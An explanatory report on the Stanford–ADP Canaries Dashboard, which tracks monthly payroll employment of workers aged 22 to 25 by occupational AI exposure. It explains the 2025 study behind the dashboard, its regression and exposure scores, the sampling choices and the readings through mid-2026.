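# The Canaries Dashboard: Stanford and ADP's monthly tracker of young workers in AI-exposed jobs

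## What is the Canaries Dashboard, and who runs it?

The Canaries Dashboard is a free public web page that tracks monthly employment at a large set of US firms, by workers' age and by how exposed their occupations are to artificial intelligence. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab runs it with ADP Research, the research arm of the payroll company ADP. The dashboard's best-known finding is that, from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 to April 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 shrank by 3.8% a year in the most exposed occupations and grew by 2.0% a year in the least exposed. These figures come from the research note that accompanied the launch, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026). Among workers of all ages, employment grew by 1.1% a year in the most exposed occupations and 2.0% in the least exposed.

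### The launch and the platform

The dashboard launched on June 10, 2026, as part of a platform called the AI Economic Indicators. In its launch announcement, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) argued that traditional economic statistics are poorly suited to tracking AI, because AI can change a job one task at a time and can benefit consumers in ways that ordinary price measures miss. As a result, the lab argued, real shifts might go unnoticed or be noticed only long after they began. Erik Brynjolfsson, the economist who directs the lab, called this "flying blind" and said that relying on anecdotes or lagging indicators was too risky for anyone.

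The criticism that official figures are too coarse is stronger than the criticism that they come late. The government's Current Population Survey of households is already monthly, but in any one month it reaches very few 23-year-old software developers. The Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages draws on tax data and covers almost every US job, but is published only four times a year. ADP's payroll records are monthly and detailed enough to follow more than 730 occupations. They don't represent the whole labor market, though, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab presents the dashboard as a complement to nationally representative data.

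The platform started with three dashboards, each updated on its own schedule. The Canaries Dashboard covers jobs. The Takeoff Tracker, which the Stanford Digital Economy Lab had renamed the Transformation Tracker by August, follows 12 national indicators, such as productivity growth and the share of income that goes to owners of capital, for signs of explosive AI-driven growth. The lab sees no decisive evidence of such growth so far. The Adoption Monitor gathers surveys of how many people and firms say they use AI. In one survey series, 62% of US respondents reported using generative AI at work or in private life in May 2026.

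The Stanford Digital Economy Lab plans more dashboards. It lists five questions for the whole effort on the platform's home page, about employment and wages, national output, benefits to consumers, hiring and skills, and the ways people use AI. The Canaries Dashboard addresses the first, although its charts so far cover employment but not wages. The philanthropic funders Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences, the Siegel Family Endowment and individual donors fund the work. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in the Fortune article *‘It’s not going away’* that the lab regards the Canaries Dashboard as the platform's highest-profile product.

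### The people and institutions

The dashboard is essentially a monthly re-run of the 2025 study *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which Brynjolfsson wrote with two colleagues at the lab: Bharat Chandar, a labor economist and postdoctoral fellow, and Ruyu Chen, a research scientist who works with large payroll datasets. Connacher Murphy, a research manager, turns the lab's studies into measures that update regularly. All four are Stanford members of the dashboard's team.

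The ADP partner is Nela Richardson, the company's chief economist and head of ADP Research. ADP is the largest payroll processor in the United States and handles the pay of more than 26 million people, about one in six US workers. It can therefore see who is on its clients' payrolls each month without a survey. The Stanford researchers use an anonymized version of those records.

ADP pays roughly one in six American workers, but the dashboard uses data on far fewer. At launch, it used records from 25,000 firms that had employed 4.6 million workers with a known occupation in November 2022, fewer than one in five of the people ADP pays. ADP's coverage is easy to confuse with the dashboard's. Lichtenberg, for instance, wrote that the dashboard processes data on roughly one in six American workers.

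Stanford and ADP had worked together before. ADP Research produces its National Employment Report, a widely followed monthly estimate of private-sector jobs, with the lab (AZ Big Media). In January 2026 the two organizations also presented a joint project at the World Economic Forum in Davos. In *AI and the great job unbundling*, Brynjolfsson and Richardson (2026) proposed treating each job as a bundle of tasks and estimating what employers pay for each task. Their software compares the text of millions of job postings from 2016 to 2025 with a federal catalog of more than 19,000 work tasks. Hedonic regression, a statistical method, then splits wages among the tasks, much as an appraiser might estimate what an extra bedroom adds to a house's price. A first result followed in July 2026, when Richardson and Wang found that design and evaluation tasks were associated with higher pay than maintenance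 and monitoring in a selected sample of information technology jobs.

The Davos project and the dashboard share data and people, and descriptions of the two sometimes mix them up. In her June post introducing the dashboard, *Taking the guesswork out of AI prognostications*, Richardson wrote that it captures change at the level of tasks, but it counts people by occupation. If a junior accountant keeps the job but hands half the work to a chatbot, the employment count stays the same.

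### The terms, with examples

**AI exposure** is a score for how much of an occupation's work current AI could speed up or do. Customer service representatives score high because they spend much of the day answering questions, which a chatbot can attempt. Home health aides, who help patients wash and dress, score low. The scores come from a 2024 study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, and they don't measure whether anyone uses AI. Each score applies to a whole occupation, so customer service representatives have the same exposure whether their call center has never bought an AI tool or has turned most of its calls over to a chatbot.

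For actual use the dashboard has a separate set of charts, which draw on records from Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude. Those records distinguish automation, where a person hands over a task, from what the dashboard calls complementary usage, where person and AI work on it together. Asking a chatbot for a cover letter and sending off whatever comes back is automation. Going back and forth with it over a draft is complementary usage. (Anthropic's own word for the latter is "augmentation", and both words appear on the dashboard.)

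An **exposure quintile** is one of five groups of about 146 occupations, made by ranking just over 730 occupations from least to most exposed to AI and dividing the list into fifths. Each occupation counts once, regardless of how many people it employs, so the quintiles hold very unequal numbers of workers. In November 2022, the least exposed quintile held 6.4% of the workers in the sample. The most exposed, which includes software developers and customer service representatives, held 38.3%, almost double the 20% a reader might assume.

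**Year-over-year change** compares employment in a month with the same month a year earlier, so that regular seasonal hiring isn't mistaken for growth. If a toy shop employs 10 people every November and 15 every December, its staff grows by half between the two months, but its year-over-year change is zero. Young people's employment is also seasonal, since many graduates start work in summer. Richardson, in *Canaries Dashboard*, the first of ADP's monthly posts on the readings, reported a year-over-year fall of 4.3% in June 2026 for workers aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed jobs. For every 1,000 such workers on the sampled payrolls in June 2025, there were 957 a year later.

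Stanford and ADP also quote a longer measure, the **annual rate since November 2022**, which is the average yearly growth or decline since that month. One measure can show growth while the other shows decline. In April 2026, employment of workers of all ages in the most exposed occupations was 0.2% lower than a year before, but it had grown by an average of 1.1% a year since November 2022. Richardson wrote in June that annual employment growth in exposed occupations "has increased by 1.1 percent", which sounds like an acceleration, but the research note makes clear that 1.1% is the growth rate itself.

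The dashboard uses November 2022 as its baseline because OpenAI released ChatGPT that month, introducing the general public to generative AI, software that produces text and other content on request. The employment index equals 100 in that month for every group, so a later value of 90 means the group has lost a tenth of its jobs in the sampled firms. The index reflects everything that has affected young workers' employment since then, including changes in interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. Employers did not reorganize their work as soon as ChatGPT appeared, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab itself thinks that forces other than AI probably drove the declines before 2024.

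In this report, "early-career workers" means workers aged 22 to 25, as it does in the Stanford lab's publications. ADP's monthly posts also use the term for workers aged 26 to 30, whose numbers are milder.

### The canary image

Miners once carried canaries underground because the birds reacted to dangerous gas before people did (MindLounge, *Where did the first rung go?*, 2026). In the 2025 study and the dashboard, the canaries are young workers in AI-exposed occupations. The idea is that if AI reduces employment in some kinds of work, the decline should appear first among these workers, while national totals still look healthy.

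Counting young workers separately can reveal job losses that are hard to see in total employment. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of employment in the sample in November 2022, or about 340,000 of 4.6 million people. If one in ten of them left the payrolls and nothing else changed, total employment would fall by less than 1%, which an ordinary year's growth could easily hide.

But the canary metaphor also implies two things that the payroll data do not show. The first is that the cause is known. Miners knew that a collapsed canary meant gas, whereas employers can stop hiring 23-year-olds for many reasons. The second is that the harm will spread, as gas that overcame the bird would reach miners who stayed where they were. Whether a decline among young workers will spread to older ones is an open question, which the dashboard is partly meant to answer. When Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen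 returned to the metaphor in August, in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they wrote that they wanted to spot changes early, understand the mechanisms and "track whether they spread". A canary is "an early warning, not a verdict", according to *In AI-exposed jobs, only the youngest workers are losing ground* (2026), a chart post based on the dashboard.

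### Where the readings appear

The Stanford lab publishes the dashboard mainly on its website, where visitors can pick an age group and see one line for each exposure quintile. Other charts follow single occupations, such as software developers and stock clerks, or show women and men separately. The lab updates the page monthly. At launch, it planned to publish on the Wednesday after the week of the government's jobs report, according to a Bloomberg television interview with Richardson (on Dailymotion).

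Since July 2026 ADP Research has also published a short monthly post by Richardson with the headline year-over-year figures. The July post covers June, and the August post covers July. The June launch had a longer delay, with data only through April. On July 22 Brynjolfsson, Richardson, Murphy, Chandar and Chen presented that month's update and took questions in an hour-long public webinar. The recording is on the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking AI’s Impact* (2026) page.

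The two partners describe the dashboard somewhat differently. Richardson wrote in June that it had "already shown us AI's effects" on software development and customer service, and ADP promises in its monthly posts to replace guesswork about AI's impact with data. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab states on the dashboard page that it measures a correlation between exposure and employment, "rather than a causal link between the two." Stanford's wording is the accurate one. The payroll records contain people's ages, occupations and employment, but a reader who sees the numbers only in ADP's posts could easily conclude that the records identify AI as the cause.

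## What did the 2025 study find?

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found that employment of young workers had fallen since late 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. Their first version, dated August 26, 2025, used ADP payroll records up to July and showed a 13% decline for young workers relative to workers of the same age, at the same firms, in the least exposed occupations. A second version, dated November 13, used data up to September and showed a 16% relative decline. In February 2026 they added a note on timing, in which they attributed part of the early decline to causes other than AI.

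### The six facts

The authors present their findings as six numbered facts. The numbering here follows the November version.

Fact 1 is that employment fell substantially among early-career workers in the most exposed occupations. The main examples are software developers and customer service representatives. By July 2025, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 was nearly 20% below its late-2022 peak. For customer service representatives of that age, the fall was nearly 11%, according to ADP Research's *Yes, AI is affecting employment. Here's the data* (2025), a post that accompanied the first version. In both occupations, employment was mostly flat among workers aged 26 to 30 and grew among older workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still gave 20% for young developers in conference slides from January 2026, which used data up to September.

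The August version also charts four less exposed occupations. Among marketing and sales managers, in the second most exposed quintile, employment of the youngest workers fell too, but by less. Among production supervisors, in the middle quintile, it rose, though more slowly than for supervisors over 35. Employment trends for stock clerks showed no obvious difference by age. Among health aides, in the least exposed quintile, employment grew faster for young workers than for older ones, the reverse of the pattern in software. The authors chose these occupations as illustrations, so the ordering proves little by itself, but the charts covering all occupations also show employment diverging by exposure among early-career workers, with much smaller differences at older ages.

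Fact 2 is that total employment kept growing while employment of workers aged 22 to 25 stagnated. The exposed occupations account for the stagnation. In the two most exposed quintiles, early-career employment fell by 6% between late 2022 and September 2025, while employment of older workers rose by 6% to 9%. In less exposed jobs, young workers' employment grew about as fast as everyone else's. (ADP Research gives growth of 6% to 13% for workers over 30 in exposed jobs, but in the paper that range describes the three less exposed quintiles.)

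Fact 3 separates automation from augmentation, which is called "complementary usage" on the dashboard. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of conversations by type. Pasting error messages back until the code runs counts as automation, while learning about a subject or asking Claude to check one's own work counts as augmentation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that early-career employment fell in occupations where people mostly use Claude for automation, such as software development and accounting, and grew in those with the highest augmentation shares, including management and nursing.

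The augmentation half of this result is harder to interpret because people hardly use Claude for occupations in the two quintiles with the lowest augmentation shares. The average occupation in those quintiles accounts for 0.01% or 0.09% of conversations, compared with 0.33% to 0.47% in the other three. Ranking occupations by augmentation therefore partly ranks them by whether anyone uses Claude for them. The authors report similar results after dropping occupations with little Claude use, which reduces this concern.

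The 13% and 16% figures come from Fact 4. The decline remained when the authors compared young workers within the same firm, using a regression explained below.

Fact 5 is that pay moved much less than employment. Annual base salaries, adjusted for inflation, followed similar paths whatever the workers' age or exposure. One possible reason is that wages are "sticky", meaning employers are reluctant to cut them, so a fall in demand for workers affects headcount first. In November the authors added another possibility, that AI raises wages for as many workers as it hurts. Base salary excludes bonuses, overtime, commissions and company shares, so the data would not show cuts to those.

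Fact 6 is that the pattern mostly holds when the authors change the sample. It remains without computer occupations and without information-sector firms. It also appears in jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller, and among men and women separately. Two of the August checks gave less clear results. In occupations where more than 70% of workers have a college degree, employment fell overall, but the difference between more and less exposed jobs was less pronounced. In a longer sample starting in 2018, employment in the most exposed quintile was already growing more slowly from around 2020, well before ChatGPT. That earlier slowdown did not appear when the authors ranked occupations by Claude use instead of exposure score.

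The authors suggest that language models, which learn from text, are better at replacing "book-learning" than the tricks people pick up on the job. New graduates have plenty of book-learning but little job experience, which could explain why AI would affect a 23-year-old programmer before a 45-year-old one. The 2025 versions leave testing this explanation to later research.

### The regression behind the 13% and 16%

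A fall in young people's employment in exposed occupations could have more to do with their employers than with their occupations. Suppose high interest rates hurt technology companies, and technology companies employ an unusual number of young people in exposed jobs. Employment in those jobs would then fall even if AI had no effect at all. To deal with this problem, the authors compared more and less exposed workers inside the same firm in the same month. They estimated the following equation separately for each age group:

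$$\log(E[y_{f,q,t}]) = \sum_{q' \neq 1} \sum_{j \neq -1} \gamma_{q',j}\, 1\{t=j\}\, 1\{q'=q\} + \alpha_{f,q} + \beta_{f,t} + \epsilon_{f,q,t}$$

- $f$ is a firm, $q$ is an exposure quintile from 1 (least exposed) to 5 (most exposed), and $t$ is a month. The months are numbered so that $t=-1$ is October 2022, the last month before ChatGPT.
- $y_{f,q,t}$ is the number of workers in the age group whom firm $f$ employs in quintile $q$ in month $t$. $E[\ ]$ denotes the expected value and $\log$ the natural logarithm.
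- $q'$ and $j$ are counters that run through the quintiles and months. The expression $1\{\ \}$ equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 when it is false, so the double sum selects the one coefficient that belongs to a given quintile and month.
- $\gamma_{q',j}$ is the result of interest. It measures how employment in quintile $q'$ has changed between October 2022 and month $j$, relative to the change in quintile 1. The sums leave out quintile 1 and October 2022 because they are the points of comparison.
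- $\alpha_{f,q}$, the firm-quintile effect, allows each firm its own usual number of workers in each quintile.
- $\beta_{f,t}$, the firm-time effect, absorbs anything that raises or lowers employment in all of a firm's quintiles by the same proportion in a given month.
- $\epsilon_{f,q,t}$ is the error term, for variation that the rest of the equation leaves unexplained.

The study uses a Poisson regression, a standard choice for counts. The authors preferred it to an ordinary regression on logarithms because some firms have no young workers in a quintile in some months, and zero has no logarithm.

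An invented hospital shows what the equation compares. It employs young people both to answer billing questions by phone and to look after patients.

| Workers aged 22 to 25 | October 2022 | July 2025 | Remaining share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service representatives (most exposed) | 50 | 40 | 0.80 |
| Nursing aides (least exposed) | 100 | 90 | 0.90 |

After a few bad years, the hospital employs 10% fewer aides and 20% fewer representatives. The firm-quintile effects account for the hospital having started with twice as many aides as representatives, and the firm-time effect removes the 10% decline that the two groups share. That leaves 0.80 divided by 0.90, or 0.89, so the hospital has 11% fewer representatives than it would have if their number had kept pace with the aides'. The logarithm of 0.89 is about −0.12, which economists call a decline of 12 log points. If both groups had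 shrunk by the same percentage, the result would have been zero.

The authors' August 2025 estimate for early-career workers in the most exposed quintile, across all the firms in the regression, was also 12 log points, and their November estimate was 15. The estimates for older age groups were much smaller and not statistically significant, so chance could easily account for them.

The published declines of 13% and 16% look slightly too high. A decline of 12 log points is a fall of about 11%, since $e^{-0.12}$ is 0.887, and a decline of 15 log points is a fall of about 14%. The published figures seem to come from converting in the wrong direction. They match $e^{0.12}$ and $e^{0.15}$, which are 1.127 and 1.162, and those show how far the less exposed group is ahead, not how far the more exposed group is behind. In the hospital example, the aides end up 12.5% ahead of the representatives,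 and the representatives 11% behind the aides. The error makes little difference to the finding, and everyone quotes 13% and 16%.

The 13% and 16% figures measure how far employment of young workers in exposed jobs fell relative to a comparison group. People commonly misread them as the share of jobs lost. Early-career employment in the two most exposed quintiles was down 6% in both versions of the paper, so the rise from 13% to 16% does not mean that another 3% of exposed young workers left the payrolls between July and September.

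The regression also covers fewer employers than the charts do. A firm had to employ at least ten workers aged 22 to 25 in every month, and an average of about two in each exposure quintile. A small software company with no low-exposure jobs would not qualify. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported in August 2025 that these limits did not affect the results. But the within-firm estimates proved more sensitive in their August 2026 revision, which presents a simpler measure first.

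Firm-time effects remove only what affects a whole firm equally. If companies hired too many young programmers after the pandemic and then cut back on programmers alone, the regression would still show a decline, a possibility the authors mention. The method can also miss real effects of AI, because a firm that used AI to shrink every department by the same proportion would add nothing to the estimate.

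### The February 2026 note on timing

In the simple employment charts, employment of young workers in exposed jobs starts to fall soon after the release of ChatGPT. The November version described the patterns as most acute from late 2022 and early 2023, when generative AI tools were spreading rapidly. Three months later, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) qualified this timing. When the regression includes firm-time effects, the paper's broadest set of controls, the decline in exposed occupations becomes statistically significant only in 2024.

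They concluded that the earlier declines were "likely (at least partly)" due to other factors. AI may still have had a small effect in 2023, which the regression might be unable to distinguish from chance. But their conclusion means that the downturn right after ChatGPT's release, the most striking feature of the charts, is weak evidence about AI. The note also describes the paper's best-known example, the steep fall in employment of young software developers, as "a consequence of various factors".

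The later date fits better with what the technology could do. On SWE-bench, a test that asks AI systems to fix real software problems, the best score rose from 4.4% in 2023 to 71.7% in 2024, according to figures cited in the paper. Few employers could have replaced junior programmers with the chatbots of 2022. Three other Stanford economists, Neale Mahoney, Erika McEntarfer and Karsen Wahal, reached a similar view in *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. They thought it plausible that other forces drove the fall in young workers' hiring around 2022, and found a direct effect of AI more plausible by 2024, when the models were better and more firms used them. The February result therefore removes the first year or so of the apparent effect and leaves a later, more plausible one, but it does not show that AI caused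 the later one.

### What the authors claimed

Many accounts of the study made stronger causal claims than its authors did. Gizmodo titled its article *AI Is Crushing the Early Career Job Market, Stanford Study Finds*, and ADP Research used a headline that began "Yes, AI is affecting employment". The paper's abstract describes the results as "early, large-scale evidence consistent with the hypothesis" that AI is beginning to significantly affect entry-level workers. In the November version, the authors also cautioned that factors other than generative AI might have influenced the facts they documented.

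"Consistent with" is a modest claim, because payroll records would look roughly the same if something other than AI were reducing the demand for junior staff. The authors are partly responsible for the stronger reading, since their subtitle refers to facts about the "Employment Effects of Artificial Intelligence", which assumes that AI is the cause. By February they were asking readers not to treat AI as the "sole determinant" of employment.

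The 2025 versions count the people on the payroll each month. That number can fall without layoffs if firms stop replacing those who leave, so it isn't enough to show that "AI is displacing entry-level work," which is also a claim about how the jobs disappeared. The wording in the January slides was more careful: AI "may be diminishing hiring" for exposed entry-level jobs, and its effect on total employment was probably still small.

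## How is each month's reading made?

Each month the Stanford Digital Economy Lab takes ADP's payroll records, keeps the firms that have used ADP for five years, and counts their workers by age and by the AI exposure of their occupation. Five exposure groups and six age groups make 30 counts. The lab expresses each count as a percentage of its level in November 2022. It doesn't run a regression, so a reading is essentially a headcount. The main judgments are whom to count and which occupations to call exposed.

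### The firms

ADP gains and loses clients over time. If a hospital with 5,000 employees moved its payroll to ADP in March, a simple count of everyone in ADP's records would rise by 5,000 that month, although the hospital had hired nobody. To avoid such jumps, the lab uses a balanced sample of only those firms with records throughout a five-year window. When the dashboard launched, the window ended in April 2026, and 25,000 of the more than half a million companies ADP serves qualified. Those 25,000 firms averaged about 184 workers with a known occupation in November 2022. ADP's clients as a whole average about 50 employees, so the rule skews the sample toward larger employers.

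A balanced sample excludes firms that switch payroll provider, as intended, but it also excludes new firms and firms that close. This can distort the reading in either direction. Suppose a startup uses AI to take business from an established design agency. The dashboard would count the agency's lost jobs but not the startup's new ones. If the agency went bankrupt, it would drop out of the sample and its lost jobs would not be counted either.

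Limiting the sample to firms present throughout can have a large effect on measured employment growth. For the August 2026 revision of their paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used a balanced sample similar to the dashboard's, in which total employment grew by 6.3% between November 2022 and June 2026. When they let firms enter and leave, it fell by 3.7%. Official nonfarm employment grew by 3.1%. They suggest that the balanced sample grows faster because surviving firms tend to be doing well. Survival probably raises all the dashboard's lines to some extent, so the difference between two lines is more reliable than the level of either. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that their results for young workers hold up when firms can enter and leave, though they caution that ADP's clients may not fully reflect new businesses.

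The five-year window moves forward one month at a time. A firm that left ADP in May 2026 was in the launch sample, but later releases exclude it and all its past data. Firms that have just completed five years with ADP are added. Because the sample changes, the figures for past months can change too. Most firms stay from one month to the next, so the effect should usually be small, but it is still better to follow a trend within the latest release than to compare figures from different releases.

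If the lab keeps the five-year rule, November 2022 will drop out of the window toward the end of 2027. The dashboard will then need a longer window or a new baseline.

### From job titles to occupations

ADP's payroll records contain more than 7,000 standardized job titles, such as "Plant documentation control specialist". ADP's researchers assign each title a code from the Standard Occupational Classification, the government's list of occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues explained in 2025 that the researchers also use the job description, industry and location to choose the code. The lab merges some codes to match the exposure data, which leaves just over 730 occupations. About 30% of workers in ADP's records have no job title, and the dashboard leaves out anyone who can't be matched to a code.

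Some of the occupation codes look wrong. In the August 2026 paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues list chief executives as the largest occupation in the most exposed group, ahead of customer service representatives, and show more taxi drivers and chauffeurs than registered nurses in the middle group. Neither seems likely. A wrong code doesn't affect the comparison between exposure groups if the right code belongs to the same group. Random errors that put workers in the wrong group would make the groups look more alike, so they are more likely to hide a difference than to create one.

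### The exposure score

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, which *Science* published in 2024, scored occupations by breaking them into tasks. They used O\*NET, a federal database that lists 19,265 tasks across about 1,000 occupations. For each task, raters judged whether a language model could cut the time a person needs by at least half, with no loss of quality. There were three possible ratings:

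- **E0, no exposure:** the model saves little or no time, or makes the result worse.
- **E1, direct exposure:** a chatbot such as ChatGPT could at least halve the time by itself.
- **E2, exposure with extra software:** the chatbot alone could not, but software built on top of it could.

Eloundou and colleagues admit that the 50% threshold is somewhat arbitrary. They combined the ratings into three scores, and the Stanford researchers use the middle one, called beta:

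$$\beta_o = \sum_i w_i\,(E1_i + 0.5\,E2_i)$$

- $\beta_o$ is the score of occupation $o$, between 0 and 1.
- $i$ runs through the tasks of the occupation.
- $E1_i$ equals 1 if task $i$ has the rating E1 and 0 otherwise. $E2_i$ works the same way.
- $w_i$ is the weight of the task. Tasks that O\*NET labels "core" count twice as much as "supplemental" ones, and the weights of an occupation add up to 1.

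E2 tasks count half because someone first has to invest in the extra software. Of the other two scores, one leaves E2 tasks out and the other counts them in full.

An invented receptionist with four tasks shows the arithmetic:

| Task | Type | Rating | Weight | Adds to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer questions by email | Core | E1 | 2/7 | 2/7 |
| Book appointments in the office calendar | Core | E2 | 2/7 | 1/7 |
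| Greet visitors and show them to a room | Core | E0 | 2/7 | 0 |
| Type up minutes of meetings | Supplemental | E1 | 1/7 | 1/7 |

The score is 4/7, or 0.57. The average across all occupations is 0.30 with human ratings and 0.34 with ratings from GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model.

The Stanford researchers use GPT-4's ratings. On the beta measure, GPT-4 and the human raters agreed 65.6% of the time. GPT-4's own ratings under two versions of its instructions agreed only 76% of the time. The ratings match better when averaged across an occupation, but an occupation near the border between two exposure groups could easily have ended up in the other group. The human ratings are also imperfect because the raters knew AI well but knew little about many of the occupations.

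The scores also date from 2023, when raters had the chatbots of that time in mind, and have not changed since. Their age matters less because the dashboard uses them only to rank occupations, and the ranking would be the same if AI had improved equally at everything. It probably has not, and the half weight for E2 tasks looks especially dated now that much of the software raters had to imagine is on sale. The lab plans to try other exposure measures.

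A high exposure score does not mean that AI will replace people, because Eloundou and colleagues deliberately left open whether AI would help workers with a task or take it over. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab also notes that its exposure measures don't account for how demand responds when AI makes work cheaper, so jobs with the same score can shrink or grow. Suppose 100 web designers build 100 sites a month, and AI doubles what each can do. If customers still want 100 sites, firms need only 50 designers. If lower prices bring in orders for 250 sites, they need 125.

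### The exposure groups and age groups

Each exposure quintile holds the same number of occupations, but the number of workers varies greatly between quintiles. The shares below come from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, and the headcounts are those shares multiplied by the 4.6 million workers in the sample. The examples are among the largest occupations that Brynjolfsson and colleagues list.

| Exposure quintile | Share of workers, November 2022 | Approximate number | Examples |
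|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (least exposed) | 6.4% | 290,000 | Housekeeping cleaners, construction laborers |
| 2 | 13.7% | 630,000 | Restaurant cooks, security guards |
| 3 | 13.9% | 640,000 | Registered nurses, truck drivers |
| 4 | 27.7% | 1,270,000 | Sales managers, lawyers |
| 5 (most exposed) | 38.3% | 1,760,000 | Accountants, software developers |

The most exposed group is about six times as large as the least exposed, so a 1% change is about 17,600 workers in the most exposed group and 2,900 in the least exposed. The two most exposed groups include 66% of all workers, so changes in those groups largely determine the change in total employment.

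The bottom group is also small enough to be a shaky benchmark. If workers aged 22 to 25 were as common there as in the whole sample, it would have only about 22,000 of them, fewer than one per firm. Many of its jobs are in cleaning, construction and factory work, and a slump in any of these would narrow the gap with the exposed group even if the exposed jobs didn't change. For their main result in August 2026, Brynjolfsson and colleagues use a broader benchmark that pools the three least exposed groups and covers 34% of workers.

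Groups with equal numbers of workers would avoid the imbalance but change what "most exposed" means. The top group would contain only the most exposed fifth of workers, little more than half as many as it does now.

The age groups are 22 to 25, 26 to 30, 31 to 34, 35 to 40, 41 to 49, and 50 and over. For privacy reasons, the researchers see only a worker's year of birth, and in the paper they estimate the month from national birth statistics. The groups don't follow the same people. An accountant who turns 26 moves from the youngest group to the next while keeping the same job. Because the youngest group spans only four years, a large part of it ages out every year, and firms must keep hiring young workers to hold the number steady.

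### The index and the annual rates

In symbols, the index for each combination of age and exposure is:

$$I_t = 100 \times \frac{N_t}{N_{\text{Nov 2022}}}$$

Here $N_t$ is the number of workers in month $t$ and $I_t$ is the index. To get from an annual rate since November 2022 back to a level, the rate has to be compounded:

$$I_t = 100 \times (1+g)^{m/12}$$

Here $g$ is the annual rate and $m$ the number of months since November 2022. April 2026 is 41 months later, or about 3.42 years. For early-career workers in the most exposed group, whose employment fell by 3.8% a year, the level is $100 \times 0.962^{3.42}$, or about 88. For those in the least exposed group, whose employment grew by 2.0% a year, it is $100 \times 1.02^{3.42}$, or about 107.

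| Workers | Exposure | Annual rate since November 2022 | Level in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 to 25 | Most exposed | −3.8% | 87.6 |
| Aged 22 to 25 | Least exposed | +2.0% | 107.0 |
| All ages | Most exposed | +1.1% | 103.8 |
| All ages | Least exposed | +2.0% | 107.0 |

A rate of 3.8% a year sounds mild, but over the whole period about one in eight of these jobs disappeared from the sampled firms. The growth in the least exposed group replaced only a small part of them. If early-career workers were spread across the exposure groups like everyone else, the decline would be about 16,000 jobs and the growth about 1,500. (The first number is probably a little high, because early-career workers are somewhat less concentrated in the exposed groups.)

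Seasonal hiring affects the annual rates since November 2022 but not the year-over-year changes. The rates to April 2026 compare an April with a November, when shops and warehouses have extra staff for the holidays. The lab describes no seasonal adjustment. The effect on an annual rate should be modest over more than three years, but a small change in the rate from one release to the next may reflect only the time of year.

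### How the method differs from the paper and ADP's jobs report

The August 2026 paper and the dashboard use the same data source and exposure score, but their figures may differ. In the paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues count only full-time workers under 70. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab says the dashboard includes "all workers matched to an occupation code", which suggests that it also counts part-timers. If so, a 23-year-old who moves from part-time to full-time work at the same firm would raise the paper's count by one without changing the dashboard's. The paper's sample also has a fixed start of January 2021, while the dashboard's window moves.

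The treatment of missing occupation codes makes a bigger difference. The 2025 versions of the paper dropped workers without a code. In August 2026 the authors began filling the gaps with a worker's most recent code or, if there was none, the next one recorded. Without this step, a worker whose code goes missing looks like one who has left. Missing codes jumped in September and October 2025, for example.

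In June 2026, employment of early-career workers in the most exposed group was 0.88 of its November 2022 level with the gaps filled and 0.92 without. The authors conclude that the choice does not drive their findings. Employment falls either way, but the decline is half as large again with filling, at 12% rather than 8%. Filling gaps with only earlier codes gives 0.93, so the difference comes from filling them with later codes. These probably add most to the early months, which raises the November 2022 base and makes the later decline look steeper.

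The lab does not describe any filling for the dashboard, but the dashboard's level of about 88 for April 2026 is closer to the paper's filled version than to its unfilled one. This may be because the samples differ in other ways, or because the two methods are more alike than described.

ADP's National Employment Report uses far more of the payroll data. It compares each workplace's employment with the week before, so a new client can enter the calculation within weeks instead of waiting five years (ADP, 2026). It then weights the results to match the national mix of industries, states and employer sizes, and adjusts them for seasonal patterns. The weighting matters because ADP's clients are a "convenience sample", as Brynjolfsson writes in *How representative is ADP employment data?* The report also corrects for the fact that employers that outsource their payroll tend to grow faster than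 others.

The dashboard makes none of these national corrections so far, but it does divide workers by occupation and age, while the jobs report divides employment by industry, employer size and region. The two can therefore move in different directions in the same month without either being wrong. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab plans to use a larger, reweighted sample in future versions.

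## What did the readings show through 2026?

In every month from January to July 2026, the sampled firms employed fewer early-career workers in the most exposed occupations than a year earlier. The decline was 4.3% in June and 3.0% in July. Across all ages, employment in the same occupations hardly changed. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab last updated the dashboard on October 21, but a search found no written figures for any month after July.

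### The monthly readings

The table lists the year-over-year changes. In each pair, the first figure is for the most exposed occupations and the second for the least exposed. A dash means the search found no written figure.

| Data month (2026) | Release date | All ages | Ages 22 to 25 | Ages 26 to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | June 10 | −0.2% / +0.1% | – | – |
| May | Apparently none | – | – | – |
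| June | July 22 | −0.2% / +0.6% | −4.3% / flat | −2.6% / +0.9% |
| July | By August 19 | +0.1% / +1.1% | −3.0% / flat | −2.1% / +1.8% |
| August | Probably September | – | – | – |
| September | Probably October 21 | – | – | – |
| October | Not out by December 5 | – | – | – |

The gaps exist partly because the lab shows its headline year-over-year figures in a graphic on the dashboard page, so the written numbers come mostly from ADP's monthly posts, which began with the June data.

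There seems never to have been a separate release for the May data. *AI and Labor Market Trends* (Chandar, 2026), a set of slides dated July 15, still used payroll records through April, and a week later the dashboard was updated with data through June. The October 21 release probably ran through September, since the July release ran through June. The lab describes the updates as monthly, but on December 5 the page still showed the October date.

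For workers of all ages, employment in the most exposed occupations stayed within 0.2% of its level a year earlier in all three months with figures. The year-over-year change was higher in the least exposed occupations, by 0.3 percentage points in April, 0.8 in June and 1.0 in July.

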